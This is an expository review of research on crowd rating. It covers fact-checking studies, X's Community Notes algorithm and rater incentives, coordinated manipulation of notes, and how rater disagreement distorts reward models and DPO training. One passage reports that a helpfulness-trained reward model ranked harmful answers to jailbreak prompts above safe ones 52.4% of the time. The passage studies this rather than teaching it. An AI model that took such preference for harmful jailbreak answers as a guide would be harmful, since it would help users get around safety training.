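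Raters who have the same facts can still disagree because they want different things from an article, and more knowledge or effort wouldn't settle that kind of disagreement. For example, one scientist gave a news report 3 out of 5 because it was neutral but offered no insight, whereas journalists regarded a short, factual report as good journalism.

Bhuiyan and colleagues tried replacing the broad question about credibility with four narrower ones. Laypeople's answers on how well the headline represented the article came closest to the experts' credibility ratings. But laypeople agreed with each other least on that question, with a reliability score of 0.16 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more on how emotional the headline was, at 0.47 to 0.52, but those answers had little relation to the experts' ratings.

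## How much does wording change the ratings?

Bhuiyan and colleagues changed how much their raters agreed by asking narrower questions. Questions that sound alike can also call for different judgements. Twitter got different survey results when it asked whether people agreed with a tweet's claim than when it asked whether the tweet was accurate. A politician's figure can be accurate but misleading because it leaves out a bad year, and an accurate note can be unhelpful because the post was obviously a joke.

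The wording of a note or of the original claim can also affect the ratings. Both are harder to study than the wording of the question, because they usually change along with the subject.

### Does the answer scale matter?

In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) had about 600 Americans rate the truth of 180 statements by politicians. PolitiFact had already judged 120 American statements, and a fact-checking unit at the Australian broadcaster ABC had judged the other 60. Each person used one of three scales: three levels, six levels, or 0 to 100. Ten people judged each statement on each scale. They had to link to evidence, using a search engine that hid the professional verdicts.

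Raters agreed little on any scale. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.066 to 0.131. The average ratings followed the experts' verdicts about equally well on all three scales. Raters struggled to separate PolitiFact's two lowest levels, "pants on fire" and "false". When the researchers merged its six levels into two, the average ratings for the truer and falser halves differed significantly on every scale.

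Average ratings from different scales correlated at about 0.55 to 0.6 for the American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones. Roitero and colleagues conclude that people tend to judge the same statement differently on different scales. However, different people used each scale, and two groups of ten would not match closely even on the same one. If alpha is roughly the correlation between two individual raters, the averages of two such groups should correlate at:

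10 × alpha / (1 + 9 × alpha)

For the alphas in this study, that gives 0.41 to 0.60, so the scale itself may have made little difference. The finest scale had drawbacks, though. People gave multiples of ten for 35% of their answers, and 22% of those who started failed the quality checks, compared with 12% on the three-level scale.

### Do narrower questions produce more agreement?

In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) had 200 raters judge the same 180 statements, again with ten raters per statement. Each rater scored a statement's overall truthfulness and then seven narrower qualities, on a five-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Correctness followed overall truthfulness most closely, with a correlation of 0.86 between the average ratings for American statements. The table shows the other six, using Kendall's tau, which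 is 1 when two sets of scores put the statements in the same order.

| Quality | American statements | Australian statements |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's trustworthiness | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Completeness | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Informativeness | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Neutrality | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Precision | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The top row could mean that people believe statements from speakers they trust, or that they judge the statement first and infer from it whether the speaker is trustworthy. The second explanation may apply to many of these American raters, since the figure is almost as high for Australian politicians, whom most of them presumably didn't know.

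The narrower questions did not produce more agreement. Alpha was between 0.02 and 0.08, and the combined answers matched the experts no better than the answers about overall truthfulness did. Raters may not have thought much about the extra questions. They spent 85 seconds on average on overall truthfulness, which included finding a source, and less than ten seconds on each of the others.

Raters' politics also mattered. Roitero and colleagues measured how well each person separated true statements from false ones. Liberals did better than conservatives by about a third of a standard deviation, and opponents of a wall on the Mexican border did better than supporters. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly. Soprano and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by La Barbera and colleagues also found a strong effect of political background. As in Resnick and colleagues' study,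 liberals may have known more or shared the fact-checkers' outlook. Roitero and colleagues pooled the three scales for these comparisons, so the results can't show whether liberals and conservatives respond differently to a change of scale.

### What happens when X changes its form?

When Birdwatch moved to three levels of helpfulness in 2021, it also dropped a question about whether the rater agreed with the note. Researchers could have used the answers to separate raters who thought a note was well made from those who just shared its conclusion. A rating from October 2023 in the Birdwatch Archive still has a zero under both "agree" and "disagree". These zeros could be mistaken for a neutral answer, although the rater never saw the question.

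The list of reasons changed as well. The tag "argumentative or inflammatory" became "argumentative or biased", and X added tags for unbiased language, for opinion or speculation, and for notes that were not needed. It retired a tag that combined opinion, speculation and bias. An apparent rise or fall in complaints about bias over these years may therefore reflect changes in the form rather than changes in the notes. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only ratings from a period when the form stayed the same. The move from two levels to three probably matters less, since raters seldom use the middle option.

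### What do the reason tags explain?

*COMMUNITYNOTES* contains 104,966 posts from 2021 to 2024 with notes that the algorithm had published or rejected. It labels each note with the reasons raters gave, from a list of eight favourable and ten unfavourable reasons. The most common favourable reasons were that a note was clear, added important context and addressed the claim. The paper gives two conflicting rankings of the unfavourable reasons, but missing key points is near the top of both.

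The tags suggest that raters care about what a note covers as well as its tone. But a tag is weak evidence of why somebody gave a rating. Only people who choose Somewhat Helpful can tick both favourable and unfavourable reasons. For everyone else, the rating determines which kind they can tick. Someone who dislikes a note's conclusion can also tick "biased" to justify a rating they had already decided on.

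Raters may also understand the tags differently, because X doesn't define them clearly. *COMMUNITYNOTES* trained language models to predict a note's verdict and its reasons from the text of the post and the note. It measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1. The best English-language model scored 0.92 on verdicts, but no model reached 0.70 on reasons. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since choosing among 18 overlapping reasons is harder than choosing between two verdicts.

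The researchers then had GPT-4o write definitions of the tags from examples of notes that had received them. Refined versions of these definitions raised the score on reasons from 0.126 to 0.344 for a model that had not been trained on the task. Models already trained on tens of thousands of examples improved by only about 0.01 to 0.02. Clear definitions might also help new raters, but the experiment tested only models.

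A note's text also reveals its subject, so a score of 0.92 on verdicts doesn't show that wording determines the verdict either. Studies of tone have the same problem. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which emotional notes got lower helpfulness ratings than neutral ones, but people may write more emotionally about subjects on which raters are already divided.

Tone can seem to affect whether notes are published when the real difference is their subject. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27.2% of notes about scams and 7.4% of notes about elections. If tone had no effect, but neutral notes were 80% about scams and 20% about elections, and emotional notes were the reverse, X would publish 23.2% of the neutral notes and 11.4% of the emotional ones, about a twofold difference due entirely to subject.

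### Do source links make notes more helpful?

The most detailed study of sources is Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*. It covers 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. About 89% of the notes had at least one link. The researchers modelled the share of Helpful ratings each note received, adjusting for the note's length, readability and tone, the post's author, whether the post was political, and differences between note writers.

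The odds of a Helpful rating were 2.33 times as high for notes with a link. If 50% of the ratings on a note without a link were Helpful, the expected share for a similar note with a link would be 70%. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the 2.33 figure as the increase in a note's chance of reaching Helpful status, but it applies to individual ratings, not to the status the algorithm assigns.

The study is observational, so the link may not cause the whole difference. Notes without links probably include more jokes, opinions and arguments that the post needs no correction. Some claims are also easier to source than others, and the model's broad split between political and other posts doesn't capture this. A note about a fake quotation can link to the original speech, but a note about a politician's motives may have nothing decisive to cite.

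Having a source mattered more than what kind of source it was. Links to professional fact-checkers raised the odds of a Helpful rating by 30%, links to public authorities or social media posts by 19%, and links to news outlets by 9%. Links to encyclopedias made no significant difference.

Solovev and Pröllochs also used political bias ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered about half of all links. The odds of a Helpful rating were about 10% lower for notes citing highly biased sources than for those citing sources with little bias. That difference would lower a 50% share of Helpful ratings to about 47%. These bias ratings don't always match raters' preferences. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the fact-checking site Snopes as more biased than Wikipedia, yet links to fact-checkers were associated with the largest increase in the odds of a Helpful rating, and links to encyclopedias with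 no increase.

Some of these results depend heavily on the statistical model. In their preprint, Solovev and Pröllochs analysed the same notes without adjusting for differences between writers, and handled follower counts and similar measures differently.

| Result | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a Helpful rating with a link, compared with no link | 2.70 times | 2.33 times |
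| Change in odds with more biased sources, political posts | −3.2% | No significant change |
| Change in odds with more biased sources, other posts | −1.3% | −5.6% |
| Change in odds with a link to scientific literature | −12% | +3% |

The second and third rows show the change for an increase of one standard deviation in bias. Raters penalised biased sources more on political posts in the preprint, but only on non-political posts in the published version. The advantage of having a link appears in both versions, but the comparison between political and other posts is too unstable to support a conclusion.

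Solovev and Pröllochs see the lower ratings for biased sources as a sign that the rating system penalises one-sidedness. But they measured the raw share of Helpful ratings, so the study doesn't test X's algorithm.

Style made little difference in the published model. Longer notes had slightly higher odds of a Helpful rating, harder language lowered the odds by about 4% per standard deviation, and positive or negative tone had no significant effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the log of the post author's follower count lowered the odds by 20%. A note's rating therefore seems to depend more on the post it is attached to than on these features of its style.

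### What do comparisons on the same post show?

Researchers can rule out the influence of the subject by comparing notes on the same post. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared notes that an AI system wrote on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. One comparison used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that the raters were also the same. This left 13,721 ratings on 663 posts. Helpfulness scores recalculated from these ratings alone averaged 0.21 for the AI's notes and 0.18 for the human notes.

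In Li and Bakker's models of the full set of ratings, the variance is 0.038 between notes and 0.020 between posts, so the post accounts for at most about half of the differences between notes. The share is probably lower, because many posts had only one note, and for those posts the model can't separate the post's effect from the note's. Notes on the same post therefore get different ratings, but they can differ in their facts, sources and writers as well as their wording.

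The facts in a note seem to have an important effect on its ratings. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing notes with the same language model and search budget. One version simply searched the web. The other first listed what was missing or unclear in the post and any existing notes, then searched for those points. Human judges preferred the notes based on the list in 59% of comparisons and rated them 0.43 points more helpful on a five-point scale. This fits the frequent complaint on X that notes miss key points.

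To isolate the effect of wording, an experiment would have to show randomly chosen raters different versions of one note, with the same facts and links but a different tone. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a related study of more than 800 participants, in which people who received critical feedback from a language model were more likely to produce better notes. But that feedback could have changed the notes' facts as well as their tone. X's archive also allows useful comparisons, since *COMMUNITYNOTES* contains 4,557 posts with both a published note and a rejected one.

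There is little evidence on whether left-leaning and right-leaning raters respond differently to wording. Solovev and Pröllochs found a slightly larger penalty for left-leaning sources than for right-leaning ones, but they didn't use raters' viewpoints, so they can't tell which raters were responsible. Li and Bakker did use viewpoints, and found that left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher. The difference could come from tone, but it could equally come from the choice of sources or the label telling raters that an AI had written the note.

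### What if the claim itself is vague?

Careful raters can also disagree because a claim has more than one reasonable meaning. Roitero and colleagues' collection includes the Australian politician Tony Abbott's 2014 claim that scrapping the carbon tax would leave "every household" 550 dollars a year better off. A rater who takes this literally can call it false after finding one household that would save less. A rater who takes the figure as an average may call it true if the average is right. A third may accept the average but find the claim misleading because it hides large differences between households. The professional fact-checkers put the claim in their middle category.

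That category combines several kinds of verdict. ABC's fact-checkers use labels such as "misleading", "overstated" and "not the full story", and Soprano and colleagues counted up to 30 different verdicts in their sample of 60 statements. A scale from false to true can't record these distinctions, so two raters can agree on exactly what is wrong with a claim and still choose different ratings.

Averages make this kind of disagreement hard to see. On PolitiFact's scale of 0 to 5, a claim averages 2.6 if six people rate it "false" (1) and four rate it "true" (5). It also averages 2.6 if four people choose "barely true" (2) and six choose "half true" (3). The first group may have read the claim in two different ways, while the second nearly agrees. Roitero and colleagues found that averages matched expert verdicts better than medians or the most common answer did, but anyone looking for ambiguous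 claims needs the full set of ratings.

Even the full set of ratings doesn't show why people disagreed. Six "false" ratings and four "true" ratings could also come from a clear claim that divides people by party, or from four people who didn't check it. A better test would be to rewrite the claim so that it has only one meaning and ask people to rate it again. If the split disappears, the original wording probably caused it.

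A verdict in the middle of the scale is not a reliable sign of ambiguity either, since "half true" can describe a precise claim that is wrong on one point. In Soprano and colleagues' experiment, raters agreed more about statements that PolitiFact had called "barely true" or "half true" than about the others, though the differences were tiny. Alpha averaged 0.09 for "barely true" and 0.05 for "half true", compared with about 0.03 for the other categories.

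On X, the problem is often that a post doesn't say what it refers to. Singh and colleagues describe a post alleging that Democrats had voted for the government to publish child sexual abuse material. The post didn't name the vote, and it attracted five notes that disagreed about whether existing law would prevent publication. The bill was the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which explicitly prohibits releasing such material, so identifying it answered the question that had divided the note writers. More evidence couldn't resolve the disagreement over "every household", which is about how literally to read the words.

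Posts that make several claims cause similar problems, as they did in Saeed and colleagues' comparison. Raters can also disagree about whether a post makes a factual claim at all. Some contributors write notes beginning "NNN", for "note not needed", to argue that a post doesn't need a correction. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that posts with such a note are more likely than others to get a published note, possibly because contributors mostly write "NNN" after someone else has proposed a correction.

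## Do raters respond to the way their ratings are counted?

A rating can also depend on what the rater expects it to achieve. People who know that votes from one side alone can't get a note published, or that they will lose points for guessing the outcome wrong, may rate differently from people who are giving an opinion. X has changed its counting rules several times, so researchers can compare ratings from before and after each change. But X didn't randomise these changes, so each comparison also includes the effects of whatever else happened at the time.

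### From majority rule to bridging

On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced its 84% rule with the bridging algorithm. It told contributors about the new rule in a banner on the rating page. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with those from the seven months after it. The algorithm's usual filters left 4,139 notes and 2,196 raters from before the switch, and 4,666 notes and 2,171 raters from after it.

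When the one-axis model was fitted to each period, raters' viewpoint factors formed two peaks, one for each camp, but the peaks were less distinct after the switch. The notes' factors changed in the same way. Monthly fits show that the change was gradual and began in March 2022. Rater leniency and note intercepts did not change significantly.

Bertani and colleagues also looked at how contributors treated one another, without using the model. They drew a positive link between two contributors if one mostly rated the other's notes Helpful, and a negative link if the ratings were mostly Not Helpful. They left out pairs with too few ratings to judge. A measure called alignment then shows how neatly contributors divide into two camps that approve of their own members and reject the other side's. A computer searches for the division with the fewest links that break this pattern, and compares that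 number with the result when the positive and negative signs are shuffled:

alignment = 1 − (pattern-breaking links / average number after shuffling)

| | Before the switch | After, all contributors | After, only contributors from the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.740 | 0.649 | 0.620 |
| Share of links that are negative | 0.320 | 0.390 | 0.446 |

After the switch, contributors rejected one another's notes more often, but whose notes they rejected depended less on their own camp. Both changes were larger among people who were active before the switch, so newcomers can't have caused them.

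The network is better evidence than the viewpoint factors. The number of people who gave any rating doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813, but the number who passed the filters hardly changed, so the model used about 36% of raters before the switch and 17% after it. The filters drop people who disagree too often with the outcome. If they removed more partisans in the second period, the remaining raters would look more moderate even if nobody had changed. The researchers found the same decline among raters who passed the filters in both periods, but this group also leaves out anyone the filters later removed. Leniency did fall significantly in this group, which fits the rise in negative links.

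Bertani and colleagues suggest that the negativity arose because contributors were trying to earn points for matching a note's final status. One obvious flaw justifies a Not Helpful rating, whereas a careful Helpful rating requires checking the sources. However, Twitter introduced those points only in September 2022, the last month of the data. Before then, contributors had only the weaker incentive of passing the filters.

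A shift in the notes' topics could also have increased disagreement while making it less partisan. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days before the switch, so more of the notes may have been about the war. In Andreou and Sirivianos's later data, notes about Ukraine divide raters less by party than election notes do, but strongly along the second axis. Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics, so they can't rule this out.

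There is no firm evidence that the notes improved. Bertani and colleagues drew 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outside evaluators judge each one. The average margin of "helpful" over "not helpful" judgements rose from 15.5 to 28.8 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

### Points for predicting the outcome

The points system, Rating Impact, gave raters a more direct reason to think about the outcome. In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would have to earn these points before they could write notes. According to the rule quoted in Social Media Today, raters earn points only for ratings they give before a note has a status. They therefore can't earn points by copying a known result, but they can try to guess it.

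In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from before and after 1 October 2022, using data from June 2022 to May 2023. They refitted the model every week and called the side of the viewpoint axis with more raters the majority. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Minority raters' average distance from the centre fell from 0.522 to 0.413, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Some minority raters moved towards the centre and others crossed to the majority side.

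The researchers also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the dividing line. Viewpoint predicted their ratings less well afterward, as the correlation between their actual ratings and the viewpoint part of the model's prediction fell from 0.792 to 0.525.

Minority raters also shifted away from contested topics. In a group of 1,052 established users, the share of ratings that went to contested topics fell by 7.5 percentage points more among minority raters than among everyone else (p = 0.028). The minority raters' total number of ratings did not fall, so they seem to have switched topics rather than become less active.

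This shift could have happened without anyone misreporting an opinion. Raters get no credit if a note never gets a verdict, and notes on contested subjects seldom get one, so an honest rater who wants to unlock the ability to write notes would do better to rate notes about scams. The move to easier subjects could also explain part of the lower correlation, because viewpoint matters less when a note doesn't divide the camps. Of the ratings that the researchers could classify by topic, the share on contested subjects fell from 90% to 85% with one method and from 78% to 50% with another.

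The topic labels are rough, though. The researchers counted the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial. Their word-based classifier matched each of two language-model classifiers on only about 11% of notes, but all three showed a shift towards uncontested subjects.

Posts on contested topics also fell behind other posts in getting published notes. The share of posts whose first note eventually became Helpful rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on contested topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on other topics. Alimohammadi and colleagues mention that X relaxed its definition of Helpful at about the same time. A looser definition would probably help notes that already had some support from both sides, so the gap could have widened without any change in how people rated.

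### A model of the trade-off

Alimohammadi and colleagues describe how a rater might balance honesty against the risk of losing points. The rater has a private belief about the note and an expectation of how the platform will judge it. Moving the rating away from either has a cost, which grows with the square of the distance. The rating with the lowest total cost is a weighted average:

rating = w × private belief + (1 − w) × expected outcome

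The weight w is 1 for a rater who ignores the points and 0 for one who only tries to match the result. Suppose a rater privately rates a note 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 but expects an outcome of 0.1. The rater would submit 0.74 if w is 0.8 and 0.42 if w is 0.4, so at the lower weight a note the rater likes gets a rating below the midpoint. In practice, the rater would have to choose one of the three options X offers.

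The researchers prove that if raters behave this way, the note intercepts settle on the wrong values for at least some notes, however many ratings X collects. The algorithm then partly measures raters' guesses about its verdict. Minority raters with mild views can also end up on the majority side of the axis, which makes the minority look smaller than it is.

These results follow from assumptions about behaviour. The model assumes that w is lower on controversial notes, which leads directly to its prediction that conformity is strongest there. It also treats the notes people rate as a random sample, which leaves out the shift towards easier subjects. Under bridging, the expected outcome depends on more than the majority's opinion. Someone in the larger camp who approves a one-sided note also loses points if X rejects it, so the incentive should pull both camps towards the centre.

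The average squared error in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76% after the dividing line. The researchers treat this as a further sign of strategic rating, but it fits the model poorly. If raters share an expectation about a note, the note intercept can absorb it, which should make ratings easier to predict. With w at 0.5, the random part of ratings would grow only if people's guesses about the outcome had more than three times the error variance of their private beliefs. The larger errors seem more likely to come from new raters and notes, about which the model had little data.

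### What happens when a note becomes visible?

X keeps collecting ratings after it publishes a note, and those ratings can lead X to remove it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* compares ratings from the four hours before and after a note first appeared. It groups raters by how their past ratings compared with those of the note's writer, and measures net approval as upvotes minus downvotes in each 15-minute interval.

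| Immediate change when X displayed the note | All displayed notes | Notes that stayed | Notes that later disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | +39.3% | +17.3% | +89.5% |
| Net approval, raters similar to the writer | +0.148 | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Net approval, raters dissimilar to the writer | −0.032 | −0.011 | −0.083 |
| Net approval, everyone else | +0.139 | +0.070 | +0.287 |

Notes that later disappeared gained more net approval than notes that stayed. Majority rule would have kept these notes up, but under bridging, support from one side counts for little. The opposition was small. A change of −0.083 lowers the balance by about one rating every three hours, and dissimilar raters gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight-hour window. A few ratings from dissimilar raters can move a borderline note below the threshold.

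The odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other posts, and 31% lower for notes on posts about science. Notes on posts by verified accounts and accounts with many followers were also more likely to disappear.

The study attributes the disappearance of notes mainly to polarised or strategic rating rather than to poor quality, partly because earlier research showed that the algorithm usually selects good notes. But good average quality is weak evidence about notes close to the threshold, and the notes that disappeared had lower scores. Some notes pass the threshold because their early raters happened to be favourable, and later ratings would pull these notes back below it even if displaying them changed nobody's behaviour.

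The study's rerun of the algorithm without dissimilar raters has a similar weakness. Removing people who usually disagree with a note's writer tends to raise the note's score whatever those people's motives, and bridging is designed to take their ratings into account. The rerun shows that these ratings affected scores, but it doesn't show that X should have ignored them.

Columbia Journalism Review reported that users on the messaging app Telegram were trying to get displayed notes removed by pushing them back to "Needs More Ratings". It is unknown how much of the opposition to notes is organised, because the rating data can't separate personal bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and coordination.

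### How much damage could biased raters do?

Simulations can give a partial answer because the researchers decide in advance which notes are helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which X's algorithm often failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes, even when every rater was honest. Coordinated groups making up 5% to 20% of raters could block most of the helpful notes they targeted, and polarisation among the other raters made this easier.

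These figures describe what could happen under the simulation's assumptions, not how often it happens on X. The simulated raters differ along a single axis, as in X's model. The error rate can also make modest misjudgements look serious, because a note just above the helpfulness threshold counts as a full error if the algorithm leaves it out.

Coordination could also work in the other direction. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming Consensus* that organised raters could push some weaker notes over the threshold in X's core model. They report that X has since added protections.

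### Moderation or conformity?

Viewpoint became less important in ratings during 2022. Bertani and colleagues suggest that bridging encouraged people to judge notes across the usual divide, while Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest that raters, especially those in the minority, hid their disagreement to protect their standing. Agreement between the camps became more informative if the first explanation is right, but less informative if the second is, because raters were then predicting the result instead of judging the note.

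The timing suggests that conformity is not the whole explanation. In Bertani and colleagues' data, polarisation began to fall six months before the points system existed, so comparing polarisation before and after 1 October partly measures a decline that was already under way. Alimohammadi and colleagues checked for a sudden drop on top of the trend and found a small one. But each of their weekly estimates uses all ratings up to that week, so a change in behaviour should appear gradually.

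Much else changed that autumn. The programme announced on 7 September that half of American users would see Helpful notes (George, Digital Trends). All American users could see them from 6 October. Twitter also began admitting larger groups of contributors, and Elon Musk bought the company at the end of October.

The points requirement also didn't apply to everyone at once. According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, Twitter notified contributors who had joined before September in December that they needed enough points to keep writing. This makes 1 October a doubtful starting date for them, but it lends some support to another of Alimohammadi and colleagues' comparisons. Between October and January, established users moved towards the majority by an average of 0.049, while users who had joined since October hardly moved. Only the established users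 faced a new rule in those months. But they also had longer rating histories, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Raters with opposing views disagree more after a note is published with a status, when new ratings normally earn no points. Conformity could explain this if raters had held back their disagreement to protect their scores. But publication also draws in people who feel strongly about the post, and they may never have held back.

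An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. X could delay the points system for a random half of new contributors. Conformity would then make the half that had points from the start less partisan than the other, while any moderating effect of bridging itself would appear in both.

Researchers could also look for evidence in the archive. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the score that X uses to filter raters ignores ratings made when a note is more than 48 hours old. Researchers could compare the same people's ratings of undecided notes just before and just after that limit. If people conform to protect their scores, their ratings should become more partisan after the limit. No change would be less informative, because many raters may not know about the limit.

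Independent checks of notes' accuracy would also help distinguish raters who had become more open-minded from those who were conforming. Open-minded raters would probably approve more of the other side's accurate notes, while conforming raters would probably also reject accurate notes they expected X to reject.

### Are paid annotators in the same position?

Companies that collect judgements for training AI models could create a similar incentive if they paid or kept annotators according to how often each one agreed with the others. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite theoretical work on crowdsourcing which concludes that people rewarded for matching a consensus have a reason to conform. That work recommends judging participants against a standard that their own answers don't determine.

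That is an argument about incentives, and the studies of X did not measure how annotators behave when they compare AI answers. The effect could be stronger among annotators because they usually can't avoid a contested item by choosing an easier one, so they may have more reason to guess what others will say. It could also be weaker because they may know less than X's contributors about how others tend to answer, which would make guessing harder. An employer could test this by randomly assigning annotators to be paid either for agreement or at a flat rate for the same items. If those paid for agreement agreed more often but matched independently verified answers no better, the extra agreement would probably be conformity.

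## When does disagreement act as noise in a reward model?

Annotators who answer honestly will still disagree, and a standard reward model has no information about who gave each label. How much this matters depends on why they disagree. If they all want the same answer but sometimes make mistakes, the disagreement is random label noise, and more labels will average it out. If they want different answers, more labels only give a more precise estimate of how many people are on each side.

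The logistic formula given earlier for turning two reward scores into a probability is called the Bradley–Terry model. Running it backwards gives the difference in reward that best fits a set of labels:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

If 80% of the labels prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

### Three ways to get 80%

Very different groups of raters would produce this gap:

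| Raters | Labels preferring A | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 80% always prefer A and 20% always prefer B | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| 60% always prefer A and 40% have no preference and pick at random | 80% | 32% | 20% |

The pooled labels for this pair look the same in all three cases, however many the developer collects. The developer can tell the cases apart by collecting repeated labels from identified raters, as the last column shows. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. The share of disagreement that is persistent grows with the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. They also prove that repeated labels can't show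 how many answers were forced guesses. To learn that, developers have to let raters say they have no preference.

The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once their views are taken into account. But someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make a mistake look like a settled view. Persistent differences between raters can also come from a lasting misunderstanding of the instructions rather than from different values.

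If every rater prefers A but sometimes picks B by mistake, hiring more such raters leaves the reward gap at 1.39. If one camp consistently prefers A and another consistently prefers B, the gap depends on who was hired. Changing the split from 80/20 to 50/50 reduces it from 1.39 to zero, even though no rater has changed their mind and the answers are the same. A company could cause this change just by recruiting annotators through a different contractor.

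### What pooled labels reward

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity. Its example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students badly need that information, but a reward model trained on customers' choices would give answers about the grant a low score, because the choices show which answer each person prefers and not how much it matters to them.

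Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count when there is hidden context. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat on each ballot. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

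| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share preferring B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Share preferring C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model puts B first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. Its fitted rewards imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Without C, the model would put A first. This isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since B is nobody's last choice. No rater made a mistake, and collecting more labels would not change the ranking.

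The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give any answer any score. Actual training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the result may not hold if some pairs get more comparisons than others. If the reward has to be a linear function of an answer's features, the fitted model can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers, according to work by Ge and colleagues described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The number of raters per comparison also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the rewards do respect majority preferences when each comparison has a single evaluator.

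The choice of alternatives can also change which answer wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of users and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinite data. In another example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Training on their pooled choices favours medium summaries, although long and short summaries both have a higher average value to users.

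Siththaranjan and colleagues also show when disagreement is harmless. If hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to the value of every answer, the fitted ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. Labelling mistakes made at a uniform rate are also harmless, because they pull every Borda count towards one half by the same proportion and so can't change the order, given enough data. Groups of raters who prefer different answers don't meet the first condition. No method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, because the labels don't contain enough information.

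Hidden context affected reward models in an experiment on real preference data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model. The two groups of raters were following different instructions, and the combined model's input did not include which instructions applied to each comparison.

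### What do noise-robust losses assume?

A loss is the quantity that training tries to minimise, and some researchers have designed losses that correct for wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They assume that every label had the same known chance of being flipped, below one half, and that flips were independent. Their loss adds weight to the recorded label and subtracts some for the reverse label, so that on average the flips cancel out. For a single pair, this amounts to correcting the share of labels:

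corrected share = (observed share − flip rate) / (1 − 2 × flip rate)

Suppose 80% of ratings favor response A over response B, and the reward model is trained on the assumption that 20% of ratings are flipped by mistake. Correcting for those flips raises A's share to 100%. This is right if every rater prefers A but mislabels the pair 20% of the time. If a consistent fifth of raters prefers B, the correction treats their real preference as error, and the fitted reward gap between A and B grows until something else in the training limits it. An assumed flip rate of 10% would raise A's share to only 87.5%, leaving B with 12.5%.

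An older "conservative" loss for noisy labels, which Chowdhury and colleagues use for comparison, does not have this effect. It mixes in some of the reverse label instead of subtracting it, which moves the two answers closer to a tie. At a rate of 20%, it fits a share of 68% and a gap of 0.75. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise this shift towards a tie as a bias, and they are right if the minority labels are errors.

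Even when their method's assumptions hold, the guaranteed bound on its error grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2 × flip rate). The bound is 1.7 times the noise-free bound at a flip rate of 20% and 5 times at 40%.

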